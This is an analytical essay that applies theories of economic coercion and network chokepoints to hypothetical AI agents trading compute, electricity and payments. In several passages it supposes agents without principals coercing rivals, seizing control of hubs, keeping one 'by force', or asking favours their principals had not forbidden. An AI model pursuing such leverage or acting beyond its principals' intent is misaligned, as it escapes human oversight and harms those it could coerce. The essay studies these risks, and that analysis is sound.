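This finding does not show that the stronger country gets what it wants. Liu and Yang say that they cannot assess the outcomes of these dealings, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. They also do not identify which country started a discussion. In one of their examples, a rise in the power asymmetry between Japan and Thailand preceded Thailand's request in 2011 that Japan grant a visa to an exiled former prime minister. Thailand was asking for a favour. More talks could therefore mean that the stronger side is making demands, or that the weaker side is trying harder to stay on good terms with it. Hirschman's idea of influence covers both, but only the first is coercion.

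Liu and Yang also study how governments change their trade when relations deteriorate. A close election in country A can bring in a government that is friendlier or more hostile to country B, for reasons that have little to do with B, and they measure how B's power over A changes afterwards. When the two countries' alignment worsens by one standard deviation, B's power over A rises from the median to the 85th percentile. B gains this relative power mainly by importing less from A, which makes B less dependent on A. B's trade policy towards A also becomes more restrictive.

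In the model, governments have a reason to intervene in this way because private importers choose the cheapest supplier and ignore that each purchase gives a foreign government slightly more leverage over the whole country. A tariff on goods from a hostile supplier can correct this. But when both sides impose tariffs, they give up gains from trade without either necessarily becoming stronger, and Liu and Yang warn that accumulating power can leave countries collectively worse off.

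### Which of the three factors apply to AI agents

The gain from trade applies most directly to AI agents, although for those in use in 2026 the principal's gain is what counts. If a firm's purchasing agent gets all its computing time from one provider, the provider has leverage over the firm. The importer's problem in Liu and Yang's model can also arise inside the firm. Suppose the firm runs many purchasing agents, each told to minimise the cost of its own contracts. They may all choose the same cheap provider, and none has a reason to consider how much its choice adds to the firm's total dependence. The firm would have to limit that dependence itself, much as a government does with a tariff.

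An agent that lost a trading partner would also have to adjust, but in different ways from a country. Instead of retraining workers or waiting for a harvest, it might have to rewrite software that its developers tuned for one manufacturer's chips, move large amounts of stored data, or wait for someone to build a substation. The difficulty varies greatly between inputs. Computing time on widely available chips resembles a good with a high trade elasticity, because many sellers offer close substitutes. Electricity at a particular site has few substitutes, because power lines take years to build. Hirschman also advised selling goods that shape the partner's habits, and software that works only with one provider's systems is an obvious equivalent. Experiments would be needed to show whether current agents ever try to make a rival dependent in this way.

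Vested interests are the part of Hirschman's account that is hardest to apply to AI agents. They still exist among the people in a firm that uses agents, where a manager whose department relies on one provider may argue against leaving it. But a future agent with a single set of goals and no principal would have no internal groups to lobby it, as exporters and regions lobby a government. A partner would lose that quiet source of influence and could influence the agent only through its losses as a whole. If the stronger side were such an agent, it could also carry out threats that a government would find politically difficult, because in a country the firms that sell to the threatened partner usually object to a cutoff.

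AI agents might also make demands over smaller differences in dependence than governments do. In Liu and Yang's model, two countries with similar dependence leave each other alone because neither would win enough to cover the fixed cost of negotiating. Software can negotiate with little effort and with many partners at once. If that lowered the fixed cost enough, an agent would have reason to press even a slight advantage. The argument is weaker if the main drawback of making a threat is the damage it does to the relationship, which easier negotiation would not reduce.

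### Hirschman's later doubts

In *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman (1978) criticised his own book for describing unequal relations without asking what forces arise in response to them. He made the same criticism of dependency theory, which explained the weakness of poor countries by their economic ties to rich ones. Dependency theorists had come to regard his book as a forerunner.

One such force is the weaker country's desire to be free of domination, which may exceed the stronger country's desire to dominate it. In the example of the two agents, the compute agent would lose 120 by refusing and 44 by conceding, so it would concede if it cared only about these amounts. If it also valued not giving in at more than the difference of 76, it would refuse, and an observer could not predict this from the trade figures alone.

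The other is a difference in attention. A large country has interests all over the world and can spend little time on any one small partner, while the small country can assign its best diplomats to the one or two relationships that matter most to it. Hirschman concluded that we cannot adequately predict how such relations develop from the ability to inflict economic harm alone.

The argument from attention probably offers weaker AI agents less protection than it offered small countries. A large agent could assign a separate copy of itself to every partner, and each copy could study its partner as closely as the partner studies it. Attention would stay scarce only where a human principal had to approve each demand. The argument from desire could offer weaker agents either less protection or more. An agent instructed by a firm to keep costs down has only the wish for independence that its principal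 gives it, and might concede whenever conceding was cheaper. A future agent that needed power from its partner to keep running, and expected further demands after the first, could have a very strong reason to break free.

Liu and Yang's second result gives some support to Hirschman's doubts. Governments that face a less friendly partner start to buy less from it, so the dependent side can act before it is threatened. If AI agents or their principals respond the same way, leverage will be greatest over those that cannot diversify or do not notice how dependent they have become until someone makes a demand.

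## Farrell and Newman's view that network hubs give power

In Hirschman's account, a small country can defend itself by spreading its trade over many partners, but this works only if those trade links are independent of one another. If a country sells to fifty others but every payment passes through one bank, whoever controls the bank can stop all fifty trades at once. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that much of the world economy depends on hubs like that bank. Against Keohane and Nye, they hold that key networks become more unequal as they grow, and that a state with authority over the hubs gains power that nobody could infer from the size of its market or its trade with any one partner.

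### Why networks grow hubs

A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. Farrell and Newman describe several ways a few nodes can end up with far more ties than the rest without anyone planning it.

One mechanism is preferential attachment, in which newcomers are somewhat more likely to connect to nodes that already have many ties. Suppose three cloud hosts (firms that rent out computing) have 6, 3 and 1 customers, and each new customer chooses a host with probability proportional to its customer numbers. The largest host has a 60 per cent chance of winning the next customer. Its expected share stays at 60 per cent, so its early lead lasts even if it arose by luck. Network effects, in which a service becomes more useful as more people use it, can make the lead grow. If the probability is instead proportional to the square of each host's customer numbers,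 the largest has a 78 per cent chance of winning the next customer, and its expected share grows.

Hubs also reduce the number of connections a network needs. SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to tell one another to move money, served about 11,000 institutions in 2016. Linking every pair directly would take some 60 million connections, but with a hub each institution needs only one. The organizations that run hubs also learn from the traffic they handle, which gives others a further reason to connect to them.

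SWIFT became a hub even though banks built it to avoid depending on one. In the 1970s First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, developed a messaging system that it hoped other banks would adopt. European banks and First National's American competitors feared depending on that system, so they built SWIFT as a cooperative and put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between London and New York. SWIFT later refused to admit the French post office, and in 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopoly and had to give open access. The ruling was meant to curb SWIFT's market power, but it also made SWIFT more central because more institutions then joined.

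Once a hub exists, a rival has to offer a better service and persuade many users to switch at about the same time. A bank that left SWIFT on its own for a better service would find few other banks there to receive its messages. Farrell and Newman call such structures enduring but not permanent, since users will leave if the disadvantages of staying outweigh the benefits.

Software agents might solve this coordination problem more easily than banks. A hundred agents could each promise to switch to a new payment service once sixty others had made the same promise. This would weaken a hub that survives only because everyone else uses it, but it would do much less against a hub that survives because it is expensive to duplicate, such as a power grid, since someone would still have to build the replacement.

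Some markets have no hub. Farrell and Newman give the example of oil, which has so many sellers that no single point controls it. But transport may still have a hub, such as the Strait of Hormuz for oil leaving the Persian Gulf.

### Observation and exclusion

Farrell and Newman distinguish two kinds of power that come from a hub. The first, the panopticon effect, is the power to observe what passes through it. They named it after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where one or a few people at the centre could watch everyone else. A state that can look inside a hub learns about dealings between other parties, including those it does not trade with. It can use this information to anticipate an adversary's moves or negotiate from a better position. Before the First World War, Britain was the centre of world trade, finance and insurance, so its military planners could see where strategic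 goods were going and how to interrupt them.

The chokepoint effect is the power to deny others the use of a hub or penalise them for using it. It works because going around the hub is slow, expensive or impossible. Britain, for example, planned to use its near-monopoly over the communications behind international trade this way. Germany responded to British control of submarine cables by trying to develop wireless.

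A hub holder can watch the other users for years without their noticing, but the target of an exclusion knows at once, and so does everyone who traded with the target. Watching can make exclusion more effective, because the hub holder learns what a target cannot do without and which go-betweens it uses to get around a ban.

The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, explains how this differs from Hirschman's kind of dependence. A country imposing an ordinary trade embargo usually needs others to join it, because a third country can step in and supply the target. Drezner argues that a state at a hub needs much less help, because rivals find it extremely hard to build a competing network from scratch.

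### What a state needs besides a hub

Private companies and cooperatives run most of these hubs, so a state has to make them act on its behalf. To do that, it needs physical or legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can use this authority, such as an agency that can demand records or order exclusions. There must also be no laws that forbid such demands or orders.

The European Union shows that authority over a hub is not enough to use it as a weapon. SWIFT is based in Belgium, but the EU had no equivalent of the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers American sanctions. The EU could act only when its member states agreed unanimously, and in practice it acted under American pressure. EU privacy law also limits what data companies may collect and keep, which makes it harder for European governments to monitor what passes through a hub.

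Farrell and Newman expect the United States and Europe to be able to both observe and exclude others in financial messaging, as long as the two agree. On the internet, they expect the United States to be able to observe others without its allies' consent, but not to exclude them, because it lacks the institutions to order American technology companies to cut others off.

### SWIFT and Iran

In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it only carried messages, like a telephone company. In an interview with the economist Paul Krugman, *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence* (Krugman 2026), Farrell recalls that SWIFT could also call on friends in the US Treasury, which at the time saw protecting the financial system from the American security agencies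 as part of its job.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Treasury reversed its position and issued subpoenas for SWIFT's data. SWIFT could hardly resist them because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. The Treasury used the data to trace terrorist finance, and the programme stayed secret until the *New York Times* reported on it in 2006. European politicians protested, but the dominant coalition in the EU quietly accepted the arrangement as long as the United States shared what it found.

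The SWIFT case is good evidence that institutions matter. SWIFT was already a hub in the 1990s, but the Treasury became willing to use it only in 2001. However, the September 11 attacks may also have made SWIFT more willing to cooperate, so the change in American policy may not explain everything.

The chokepoint effect came later, with Iran. By 2010, nineteen Iranian banks and twenty-five other institutions relied on SWIFT. In January 2012 United Against Nuclear Iran, an American campaign group, accused SWIFT of helping Iran finance a nuclear weapons programme. In February a US Senate committee approved wording that would have let the government impose sanctions on SWIFT. In March the EU banned financial messaging services for Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them. Iran's negotiators made reconnection a priority in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement,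 which restored the banks' access.

Iran clearly wanted access back, but it is harder to tell how much the cutoff contributed to the agreement, because the EU also stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012.

When the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, it again threatened SWIFT with sanctions, and this time the EU objected. SWIFT still removed key Iranian institutions, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system. Farrell and Newman had thought that the United States might struggle to act alone against concerted European opposition, because SWIFT is based in Belgium. The episode suggests that legal authority over the head office matters less than the ability to harm the operator, which the United States could do from abroad.

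### The internet

Farrell and Newman describe how hubs formed on the internet, although its designers meant it to have no centre. Messages could take another route if one failed, and in the 1990s many people concluded that no government could control it. About 300 undersea cables carry 97 per cent of the traffic between continents. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two of them off Egypt and shut down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia. Most domestic traffic in the United States and Europe passes through large exchange points, where networks hand traffic to each other. A few companies, most of them American, came to hold much of the world's personal data, and cloud providers also became hubs as businesses moved their computing to rented data centres.

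The United States used this position for surveillance. Under the PRISM programme, the government could compel technology companies to hand over records about foreigners. It also collected data in bulk from telecommunications companies such as AT&T, and from the places where undersea cables come ashore. It tapped the data flowing between Google's data centres without the company's knowledge. European states spied too, but they had fewer hubs at home and relied heavily on the intelligence the United States chose to share.

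American governments did not exclude other countries from the internet as they excluded Iran from SWIFT. Farrell and Newman give two reasons. First, the United States had left internet companies largely to regulate themselves since the 1990s, so it had few legal tools for ordering them to cut anyone off. Second, successive administrations did not want to cut countries off. They believed that an open internet spread democracy and helped American business, and using the chokepoint openly would have encouraged other governments to close their own networks. Officials even wrote exceptions into the sanctions on Iran so that technology companies could keep serving users there.

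Both reasons would lead to the same outcome, so the internet case cannot show that institutions were the obstacle. A government that wanted to exclude others might have built the legal tools, as the United States did for finance after 2001. In the same year that it left the Iran agreement, the United States cut the Chinese telecommunications firm ZTE off from American suppliers, so it was willing to use chokepoints elsewhere in technology. Farrell and Newman fairly describe the two cases as a first test of whether their argument is plausible. The cases show that hubs do not automatically give a state both kinds of power, but they do not show exactly what else a state needs.

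### A settlement hub among many agents

The chokepoint effect can be much stronger than any relation between two traders. Suppose $n$ agents all trade equally with one another, and a separate settlement agent handles every payment. There are $n(n-1)/2$ trading pairs, and each agent belongs to $n-1$ of them. If the settlement agent excludes one trader, that trader loses all its trade, but the hub loses only this share of its volume:

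$$\frac{n-1}{n(n-1)/2} = \frac{2}{n}$$

| Traders | Trading pairs | Target loses | Hub loses | Each other trader loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 100% | 33% | 20% |
| 20 | 190 | 100% | 10% | 5% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100% | 2% | 1% |

As the network grows, the hub loses less by carrying out its threat, but the threat stays just as serious for the target. The other traders also lose less, so they have less reason to object.

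Hirschman's measures would not detect this power. With 100 traders, the dependence in every pair is equal, and each trader scores only about 10 out of 100 on his index of concentration because its trade is spread evenly over 99 partners. The same network also shows the panopticon effect, since the settlement agent sees all 4,950 relationships while each trader sees only its own 99.

The result assumes that the target has no other way to pay and that all traders are the same size. If the target could settle 80 per cent of its trade by another route, it would lose only 20 per cent, although the hub would still lose 2 per cent of its volume. If the target took part in 30 per cent of all trade, the hub would lose 30 per cent of its volume by cutting it off.

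The example also assumes that the hub excludes only one trader and everyone else stays. If it excluded ten of the hundred, it would lose 19 per cent of its volume. If it excluded one trader and ten others then left because they feared being next, it would lose 21 per cent, about ten times the loss from the exclusion alone. A hub holder therefore has little to fear from any single target, but it has to consider how the other traders will interpret its actions.

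### When the most central position is not the strongest

Emerson, who defined one party's power as the other's dependence on it, later helped test whether a central position in a network gives power. In 1983, he, Karen Cook and colleagues reported experiments in which people bargained over points with their neighbours in a network. Bonacich's *Power and Centrality* (1987) describes the results and offers an explanation.

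In the simplest case, five people occupied a line:

$$F - E - D - E - F$$

Each pair of neighbours could divide 24 points, but each person could make only one deal per round. (The experiment also included some links worth only 8 points, which Bonacich leaves out of his calculations.) D is the most central by the usual measures, since D has the shortest routes to everyone else. But the Es did better, taking an average of 15.4 of the 24 points in a deal with an F and 14.0 in a deal with D.

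This is because five people can make at most two full deals in a round, so somebody has to go without. When there are two deals, each includes one of the Es, so D and the two Fs are competing for two partners. D can deal with either E, but each E can instead deal with an F who has no other possible partner.

Bonacich captures this with a measure in which a position's score depends on the scores of its neighbours:

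$$c_i = \sum_j R_{ij}\,(\alpha + \beta c_j)$$

Here $R_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are connected and 0 if they are not, and $\alpha$ only sets the scale. The sign of $\beta$ determines whether strong neighbours help or hurt. If information passes from one person to the next, a well-connected neighbour is useful, so $\beta$ is positive. If a deal with one person rules out a deal with another, a neighbour with many options is a tough bargainer, so $\beta$ is negative. With $\alpha$ set to 1, the line gives these scores:

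| $\beta$ | D (middle) | E | F (end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

Only the ranking within each row matters. D comes first when the network carries information, and E comes first when its members bargain.

This implies that Farrell and Newman's panopticon and chokepoint effects need not occur together, whatever the law allows. A node can see a lot because much of the traffic passes through it, but have little leverage because the parties on either side could do without it. A broker between two large cloud hosts, each with customers who cannot leave, would be in D's position, knowing a good deal about both hosts but able to demand little from either.

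A hub has both kinds of power when the others can reach each other only through it. Network researchers call this arrangement a star, and the textbook chapter *Centrality and power* uses it as the simple case of a favoured position. The settlement agent in the example is at the centre of one. Counting a hub's connections is therefore less useful than asking what each user would do if the hub refused to serve it.

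A hub such as a payment system can serve everyone at once, but the people in the experiments' line could make only one deal per round. A data centre with all its chips in use is closer to the experiments, because it must turn one customer away for each one it accepts. If others are waiting, it can drop a customer and lose almost nothing. Bonacich also warns that his measure ignores differences in the value of what people offer, so an agent at the end of the line that sold something irreplaceable could be much more powerful than its score indicates.

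### From states to AI agents

Farrell and Newman's theory involves a state, the company or cooperative that runs a hub, and a target. The state decides what to do, and the operator carries it out because it fears the consequences of refusing. An AI agent that ran a hub would do both itself, without a subpoena or new law, and might act much sooner than a state would. Drezner points out that the United States was central to world finance long before it made much use of financial sanctions, and that Treasury officials at first resisted them as counterproductive. An agent that handled every payment could learn from its own records, within minutes, who depended on it most.

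The condition about domestic institutions would still have a counterpart, because the agent would need the technical means to identify its target's accounts and the freedom to act against them. Its principal might forbid it to suspend accounts without approval, or the system's design might prevent it from reading customers' stored data. These limits would constrain the agent much as privacy law constrains European governments.

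The greater difficulty for an agent running a hub would be authority, because its position is closer to SWIFT's than to that of the United States. SWIFT operated the network and kept its records private through the 1990s, but it later gave in to the US Treasury, which operated none of the machines. An agent without legal title to the hub would be weaker still, since the owner could replace it and the police could enter the building. It could coerce other agents only while they had nobody stronger to call on, or while it could keep the hub by force. If an agent in use in 2026 ran a hub, its principal would have the leverage.

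The two effects would look different at different hubs. A cloud host could see when a customer's chips were busy, how much data the customer moved and where it sent the data, which might reveal that a rival was training a new model. If the host could also read the machines' memory, it could read the customer's messages and, if the customer was an AI agent, perhaps copy the agent itself. Encryption that the host could not undo would limit it to seeing patterns of use. To exclude a customer, the host could close the account, slow the machines down or refuse extra capacity at a busy time. Its strongest measure against an agent would be to withhold the saved copy that the agent would need to start again elsewhere.

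A grid operator would see much less. Its meters would show how much power a data centre was drawing, and requests for new connections would reveal expansion plans long before construction, but neither would show what the chips were doing. Exclusion would be imprecise too, because cutting the supply to a site stops everyone who uses it, including customers with no part in the dispute, and may not stop an agent whose copies run at several sites. Suddenly losing a large customer can also unbalance the grid. Delaying a new connection would be less disruptive and more selective, because it could hold back a single rival's growth without turning anything off.

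A payment processor could probably do more than a grid operator to monitor AI agents and cut them off. Its records would show who supplied an agent, who bought from it and whether it had begun paying a second cloud host, so the processor might learn that the agent was planning to leave before it could. The processor could block one account without affecting the rest, or threaten to block anyone who kept dealing with the target. The American sanctions of 2018 similarly penalised foreign firms that did business with Iran. However, losing an account would harm an agent more slowly than a power cut would.

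Agents might also be more careful about joining a hub than banks were. Drezner suggests that private networks spread partly because nobody yet saw them as a means of coercion. He thinks attempts to use energy and transport networks for coercion have seldom succeeded, partly because a government visibly backed those networks, which made others wary of joining. Potential users would probably be just as wary of a payment system that an agent openly ran for its own ends. A service that an ordinary company started and an agent later came to control would not arouse this suspicion, and its users would already be locked in.

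Even then, a hub holder in one network can be an ordinary customer in another. Farrell and Newman's later essay in Foreign Affairs, *The Weaponized World Economy*, warns that the United States now faces other powers with chokepoints of their own. Among AI agents this could happen directly, because a payment processor runs on somebody's computers, and those computers need electricity. If three different agents controlled payments, cloud hosting and the power grid, the payment processor could freeze the cloud host's account, and the host could shut down the processor's machines. The grid operator could cut power to both, but would have no income if neither could pay. Each agent could coerce ordinary customers at fairly little loss to itself, but coercing one another would hurt the coercer too, as Angell argued about interdependent states.

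## The view that economic leverage is weak or wears out

Hirschman, Farrell and Newman infer a party's power from what others would lose if it cut them off. Sceptics can accept these losses are real and still doubt that threatening a cutoff achieves much. The stronger party may already have used its advantage to get a better price, the target may fear the consequences of conceding more than those of being cut off, or the target may have found another supplier by the time the threat comes.

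### Leverage that the price already reflects

In *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, Wagner (1988) used bargaining theory to dispute Hirschman's central inference. He argued that the less dependent of two countries need not have any political influence over the other, because it has already used its advantage to get better economic terms. To get anything more, it must give some of those terms back.

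Suppose an energy agent and a compute agent, neither of which has a principal, can gain a total of 100 by trading. Without a deal, the energy agent could make 40 elsewhere and the compute agent nothing. A deal therefore adds 60, and if they split this evenly, the energy agent gets 70 and the compute agent 30. The energy agent also wants the compute agent to stop hosting one of its rivals, which would leave the compute agent 10 worse off and the energy agent 6 better off.

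The energy agent could threaten to end the trade unless the compute agent complies. But if a threat could make the compute agent accept less than 30, the energy agent would already have used it to get more money. The energy agent therefore has to offer at least 10 in compensation for something it values at 6, so it does better to drop the demand.

If the concession is worth 16 to the energy agent, a deal gains the two agents 6 in total, and if they split that evenly, the energy agent pays 13. If the dependence is reversed, so that the compute agent could make 40 elsewhere and the energy agent nothing, the compute agent gets 70 of the original 100. The energy agent can still buy the concession for 13, so dependence determines who gets more of the money but doesn't affect who gets the concession.

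Wagner's argument holds for any bargain that could not be improved for both parties at once, even if the split is uneven. He assumes that each side knows the other's position, and he warns that a party that needs the deal less may still get poor terms if it is more impatient.

### When the price leaves power unused

The argument fails if the stronger party has not used its full advantage. Firms often sell abroad at a market price that does not reflect any leverage their government might have. Wagner notes that a large state would eliminate this leverage if it set its tariffs to gain as much as possible from trade, so a state that has not done so may still have some. In Liu and Yang's model, such leverage is unused at the start because importers place their orders before any dispute arises.

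Suppose a regulator caps the price of electricity so that the energy agent gets 45 and the compute agent 55, but does not require the energy agent to sell. Without the cap, bargaining would have left the compute agent with only 30. The energy agent can now insist that the compute agent drop the rival, because complying would still leave the compute agent with 45. The energy agent might prefer more cash instead, but the cap rules that out.

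Dependence can also grow after the parties agree on a price. In what economists call the hold-up problem, one party makes an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship, and its partner then demands better terms. Suppose the compute agent can build a data centre beside the power plant for 50. Running it would bring in 80 more than the cost of generating its power, and the energy agent promises a price that leaves the compute agent 60 of this. Once the compute agent has built the site, the energy agent reopens the price, and they split the 80 evenly. The compute agent gets 40 and loses 10 overall, but it keeps running the site because closing it would lose the whole 50. If it had foreseen this, it would not have built, and the two would have missed a joint gain of 30.

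*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) applies the same idea to countries. A country that specialises leaves other technologies undeveloped, so it has only poor substitutes when a supplier starts to make demands.

Wagner's argument is probably stronger for agents that bargain continuously, because an agent that can reprice its services every hour will usually use most of its advantage. This hardly protects the weaker agent, since the energy agent in the first example takes 70 of the 100 without threatening anyone. In bargaining theory, long haggling results from incomplete information, so agents that could estimate each other's alternatives accurately might settle quickly.

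Hold-up is harder to judge. Agents that calculate well would usually foresee it, but if either side can reopen the terms every hour, no agreed price lasts long enough to recover the cost of a data centre. Agents in use in 2026 may have leverage that they cannot turn into money, because their principals set their budgets and prices. They could still ask for favours that their principals had not thought to forbid.

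### Why enemies threaten most and concede least

Drezner describes a paradox of economic coercion in which states are most eager to sanction the targets they are least likely to coerce. When two states expect future conflict, each cares about how its losses compare with the other's. A cutoff that hurts both may then appeal to the state imposing it because it weakens an enemy. The same concern makes the target resist, because any concession may help the other state in the next dispute.

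Suppose a cutoff would cost the target 10 and the sender 2, and that any concession moves value from the target to the sender. Let $w$ be the weight each side puts on the other's losses. It is 0 if a party is indifferent to them and 1 if it counts them fully as its own gain. The sender is willing to carry out the cutoff if $10w > 2$. The target will concede an amount $x$ if

$$x(1+w) < 10 - 2w$$

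The left side is what the target gives up plus the weight it puts on the sender's gain. The right side is what the target would lose from the cutoff, minus its satisfaction at seeing the sender lose 2.

| Expected conflict ($w$) | Sender's net gain from a cutoff | Most the target would concede | If the sender demands 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.1) | −1 | 8.9 | The threat is not believable |
| Moderate (0.25) | 0.5 | 7.6 | The target concedes |
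| High (0.8) | 6 | 4.7 | The target refuses and the cutoff follows |

A friend would concede the most but has little reason to believe the threat, while an enemy believes it and refuses.

Controlling a hub can make friendly targets worth threatening. If the sender loses only 0.5 from the cutoff, even the threat in the top row becomes believable, and the friendly target would concede up to 9. Drezner likewise argues that hubs make it less damaging for a sender to coerce allies as well as adversaries. When he wrote, American financial sanctions had won no concessions from Iran or Venezuela, though the threat of penalties for dealing with sanctioned countries had worked on European allies. He concludes that hubs make attempts at coercion more likely but do little to change the conditions under which they succeed.

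Agents that calculate well would avoid some of these failures. In the bottom row, the cutoff happens because the sender asks for too much. A demand for 4 would leave both sides better off than a cutoff, and in this example there is always such a demand when $w$ is below 1. When $w$ is 1, each side's loss equals the other's gain, so no demand can leave both better off than a cutoff.

But this assumes the dispute ends with the concession. If the sender demands that the target give up its second supplier, complying makes the next demand harder to refuse, so the target has to consider later demands too. Agents that bargain continuously might face the next demand within the hour. The sender would also have learned roughly how much pressure the target can bear, and could pass this on to every copy of itself. The paradox would then be stronger among AI agents that expect to remain rivals. By contrast,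 an agent that a firm has told only to close one contract has no reason to think about the next dispute, and may make concessions to a competitor that the firm will later regret.

### How a dominant power joins its threats

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger have built models of how a dominant country, which they call a hegemon, gains and loses leverage. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics*, a 2026 commentary on their work, summarises their starting point, which is that economic coercion, like war, is a bargaining problem in which power depends on the outside option, and the parties can change what that option is worth.

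In *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, buyers receive goods before they pay, and no court can make them pay in full. A supplier's main protection is to refuse all future business with a buyer that cheats. Suppose an agent rents compute from one firm and wants to borrow from another. The agent would gain 5 by cheating the compute firm but lose future business worth 12, so it pays its bills. It would gain 9 by cheating the lender and lose future loans worth only 6, so the lender refuses to lend.

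A dominant power with influence over both firms can ensure that an agent that cheats one of them loses its dealings with both. Cheating would then gain the agent at most 14 and lose it 18, so the lender can safely lend. In return, the dominant power can impose lasting demands that take up to 4 from the agent, because the agent would still lose at least as much as it gained by cheating. The agent accepts because, even after giving up 4, it has dealings worth 14, compared with 12 before.

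Clayton and colleagues use this to explain China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of official lending abroad. Borrowers also risk losing profitable trade with China if they default, so they can borrow more than they otherwise could, and China can ask for political concessions in return.

Leverage of this kind should wear out slowly, because the target benefits from the arrangement. It might be especially useful among future agents that could not sue one another. Salib and Goldstein want courts to enforce such agents' contracts, but a hub that could cut cheating agents off from both computing and payments would be a private substitute for the courts, and could demand a lot in return.

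### Why power rises steeply near full control

In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, the threat is to take away something the target already relies on. Suppose the dominant power and its allies supply a share $\omega$ of a country's imports of some input. If they withdraw, the effective price of imports of that input rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\omega}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}$$

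Here $\sigma$ measures how easily buyers can substitute one foreign supplier's product for another's, and $\sigma - 1$ is the trade elasticity that Liu and Yang call $\theta$. With the values that Clayton and colleagues use, the formula gives these increases:

| Share controlled | Financial services ($\sigma$ = 1.78) | Goods and other services ($\sigma$ = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 times | 1.15 times |
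| 80% | 7.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 19 times | 1.6 times |
| 99% | about 370 times | 2.5 times |

In 2019, the United States and its allies supplied more than 80 per cent, and in some cases more than 90 per cent, of the financial services that many countries imported. This helps explain why the United States and its allies so often use finance to coerce other countries. China's power came almost entirely from manufactured goods.

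A small alternative supplier can therefore make a large difference. Clayton and colleagues call the loss of power "enormous" if the American coalition's share of finance falls from 90 to 80 per cent, which is a slight overstatement. Their full measure also includes the target's option of turning to domestic suppliers, and with their benchmark values the coalition's power from finance falls by about a third. This is still at least three times the effect of a fall from 60 to 50 per cent. The new supplier gains less power than the old one loses, because a supplier with a 10 per cent share has little leverage of its own.

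This result may not apply to compute. The model holds prices constant, so a country that loses its main supplier can buy as much as it likes from the others at the old price. A cloud host with a tenth of the market and no idle machines could not take on customers that a larger host had cut off. An agent would need to reserve capacity with the smaller host in advance, and the amount it reserved would matter more than the host's market share.

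Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares concentration across the inputs to AI. One firm does close to 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The cloud market is about as concentrated as a market of seven equal-sized firms. On these figures, the steepest part of the curve applies to the firms that make chips, and much less to the cloud firms that rent them out.

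Akimitsu also explains why the threat at such a chokepoint is lost supply rather than a higher price. If a component makes up 1 per cent of a machine's cost, doubling its price raises that cost by only 1 per cent, but withholding it stops production. A supplier that charges an ordinary price for the component is charging far less than its customers would pay to avoid losing it, so it has unused bargaining power, which Wagner's argument assumes does not exist.

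### Why targets cut their dependence beforehand

A target that expects coercion can prepare for it. In Clayton and colleagues' model, governments first decide how far their firms may rely on the dominant power's services. The dominant power then makes each firm a take-it-or-leave-it demand, and production follows.

Suppose a country could use its own payment system or a global one that the dominant power controls. If all the country's firms use the home system, it is worth 60 to the country. If most of them move to the global system, the country's payments are worth 100, but the neglected home system would be worth only 40 if the country had to rely on it alone. The dominant power can then demand up to 60, leaving the country with 40. A government that foresees this bans the global system and keeps 60, and the dominant power gets nothing.

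In this example, the leverage disappears before anyone uses it because the government acts on what it expects. Drezner similarly observes that many actual attempts to exploit hubs failed because possible targets had already taken precautions.

In the example, each country gives up 40 by taking precautions, and each one that leaves makes the global system less useful to the rest, which may then leave too. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". In their basic model, every country would be better off if no dominant power could coerce anyone. Complete separation is an extreme result that depends on the home system getting worse when fewer people use it. If a country can do nothing in advance to improve its fallback, it has no reason in their model to cut its dependence. An agent that rents standard chips by the hour might be in this position, whereas an agent that could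 move its software to a second manufacturer's chips before a dispute would have good reason to do so.

Small buyers may prepare too little even when preparing would help. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, compares coercing a country's firms with coercing its government. When a firm gives up a rival technology under pressure, it ignores the loss to the firms still using that technology, which becomes less useful to them. A government takes that loss into account.

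For example, suppose ten agents use an independent cloud host whose service improves as more agents use it. With all ten, it is worth 10 to each. A dominant host pressures them to leave one at a time. The first loses 10 by leaving, the second 9, and the last only 1, so the dominant host has to overcome losses of 55 in total. If the ten decided together, they would count the full loss of 100, so they would resist pressure that could make them leave one by one.

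The dominant power also gains an advantage from dealing with a government. Clayton and colleagues imagine one industry that depends entirely on the dominant power's goods and another that uses the rival technology but needs those goods much less. Threatening the second industry directly may not be enough. A government cares about both, so the dominant power can threaten the first industry to make the government restrict the second. Similarly, if a firm runs many AI agents, a supplier could threaten the agents that depend on it most to make the firm change what the others do.

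Whether this kind of leverage wears out faster among AI agents depends partly on whether they can act together. Agents that calculate well would notice a growing dependence early and could promise to switch to an alternative together. But each would still want the others to bear the burden of maintaining that alternative, and promises would not replace physical infrastructure such as a power grid.

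### Why a dominant power may promise moderation

In the payment example, the dominant power gets nothing because it would take too much. If it promised to take only 20 per cent of what the country gains from having both systems, the country would join, because keeping 80 is better than the 60 it would have on its own. The dominant power would then collect 20. Any share below 40 per cent would persuade the country to join.

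Clayton and colleagues use this to explain why a powerful state might support international organisations whose rules restrict its behaviour. The rules reduce what the state can take from each country, but they give other countries less reason to build alternatives, so restraint may help it keep more power. In their general model, the best promise balances the extra revenue from taking a higher share against the trade lost as a result.

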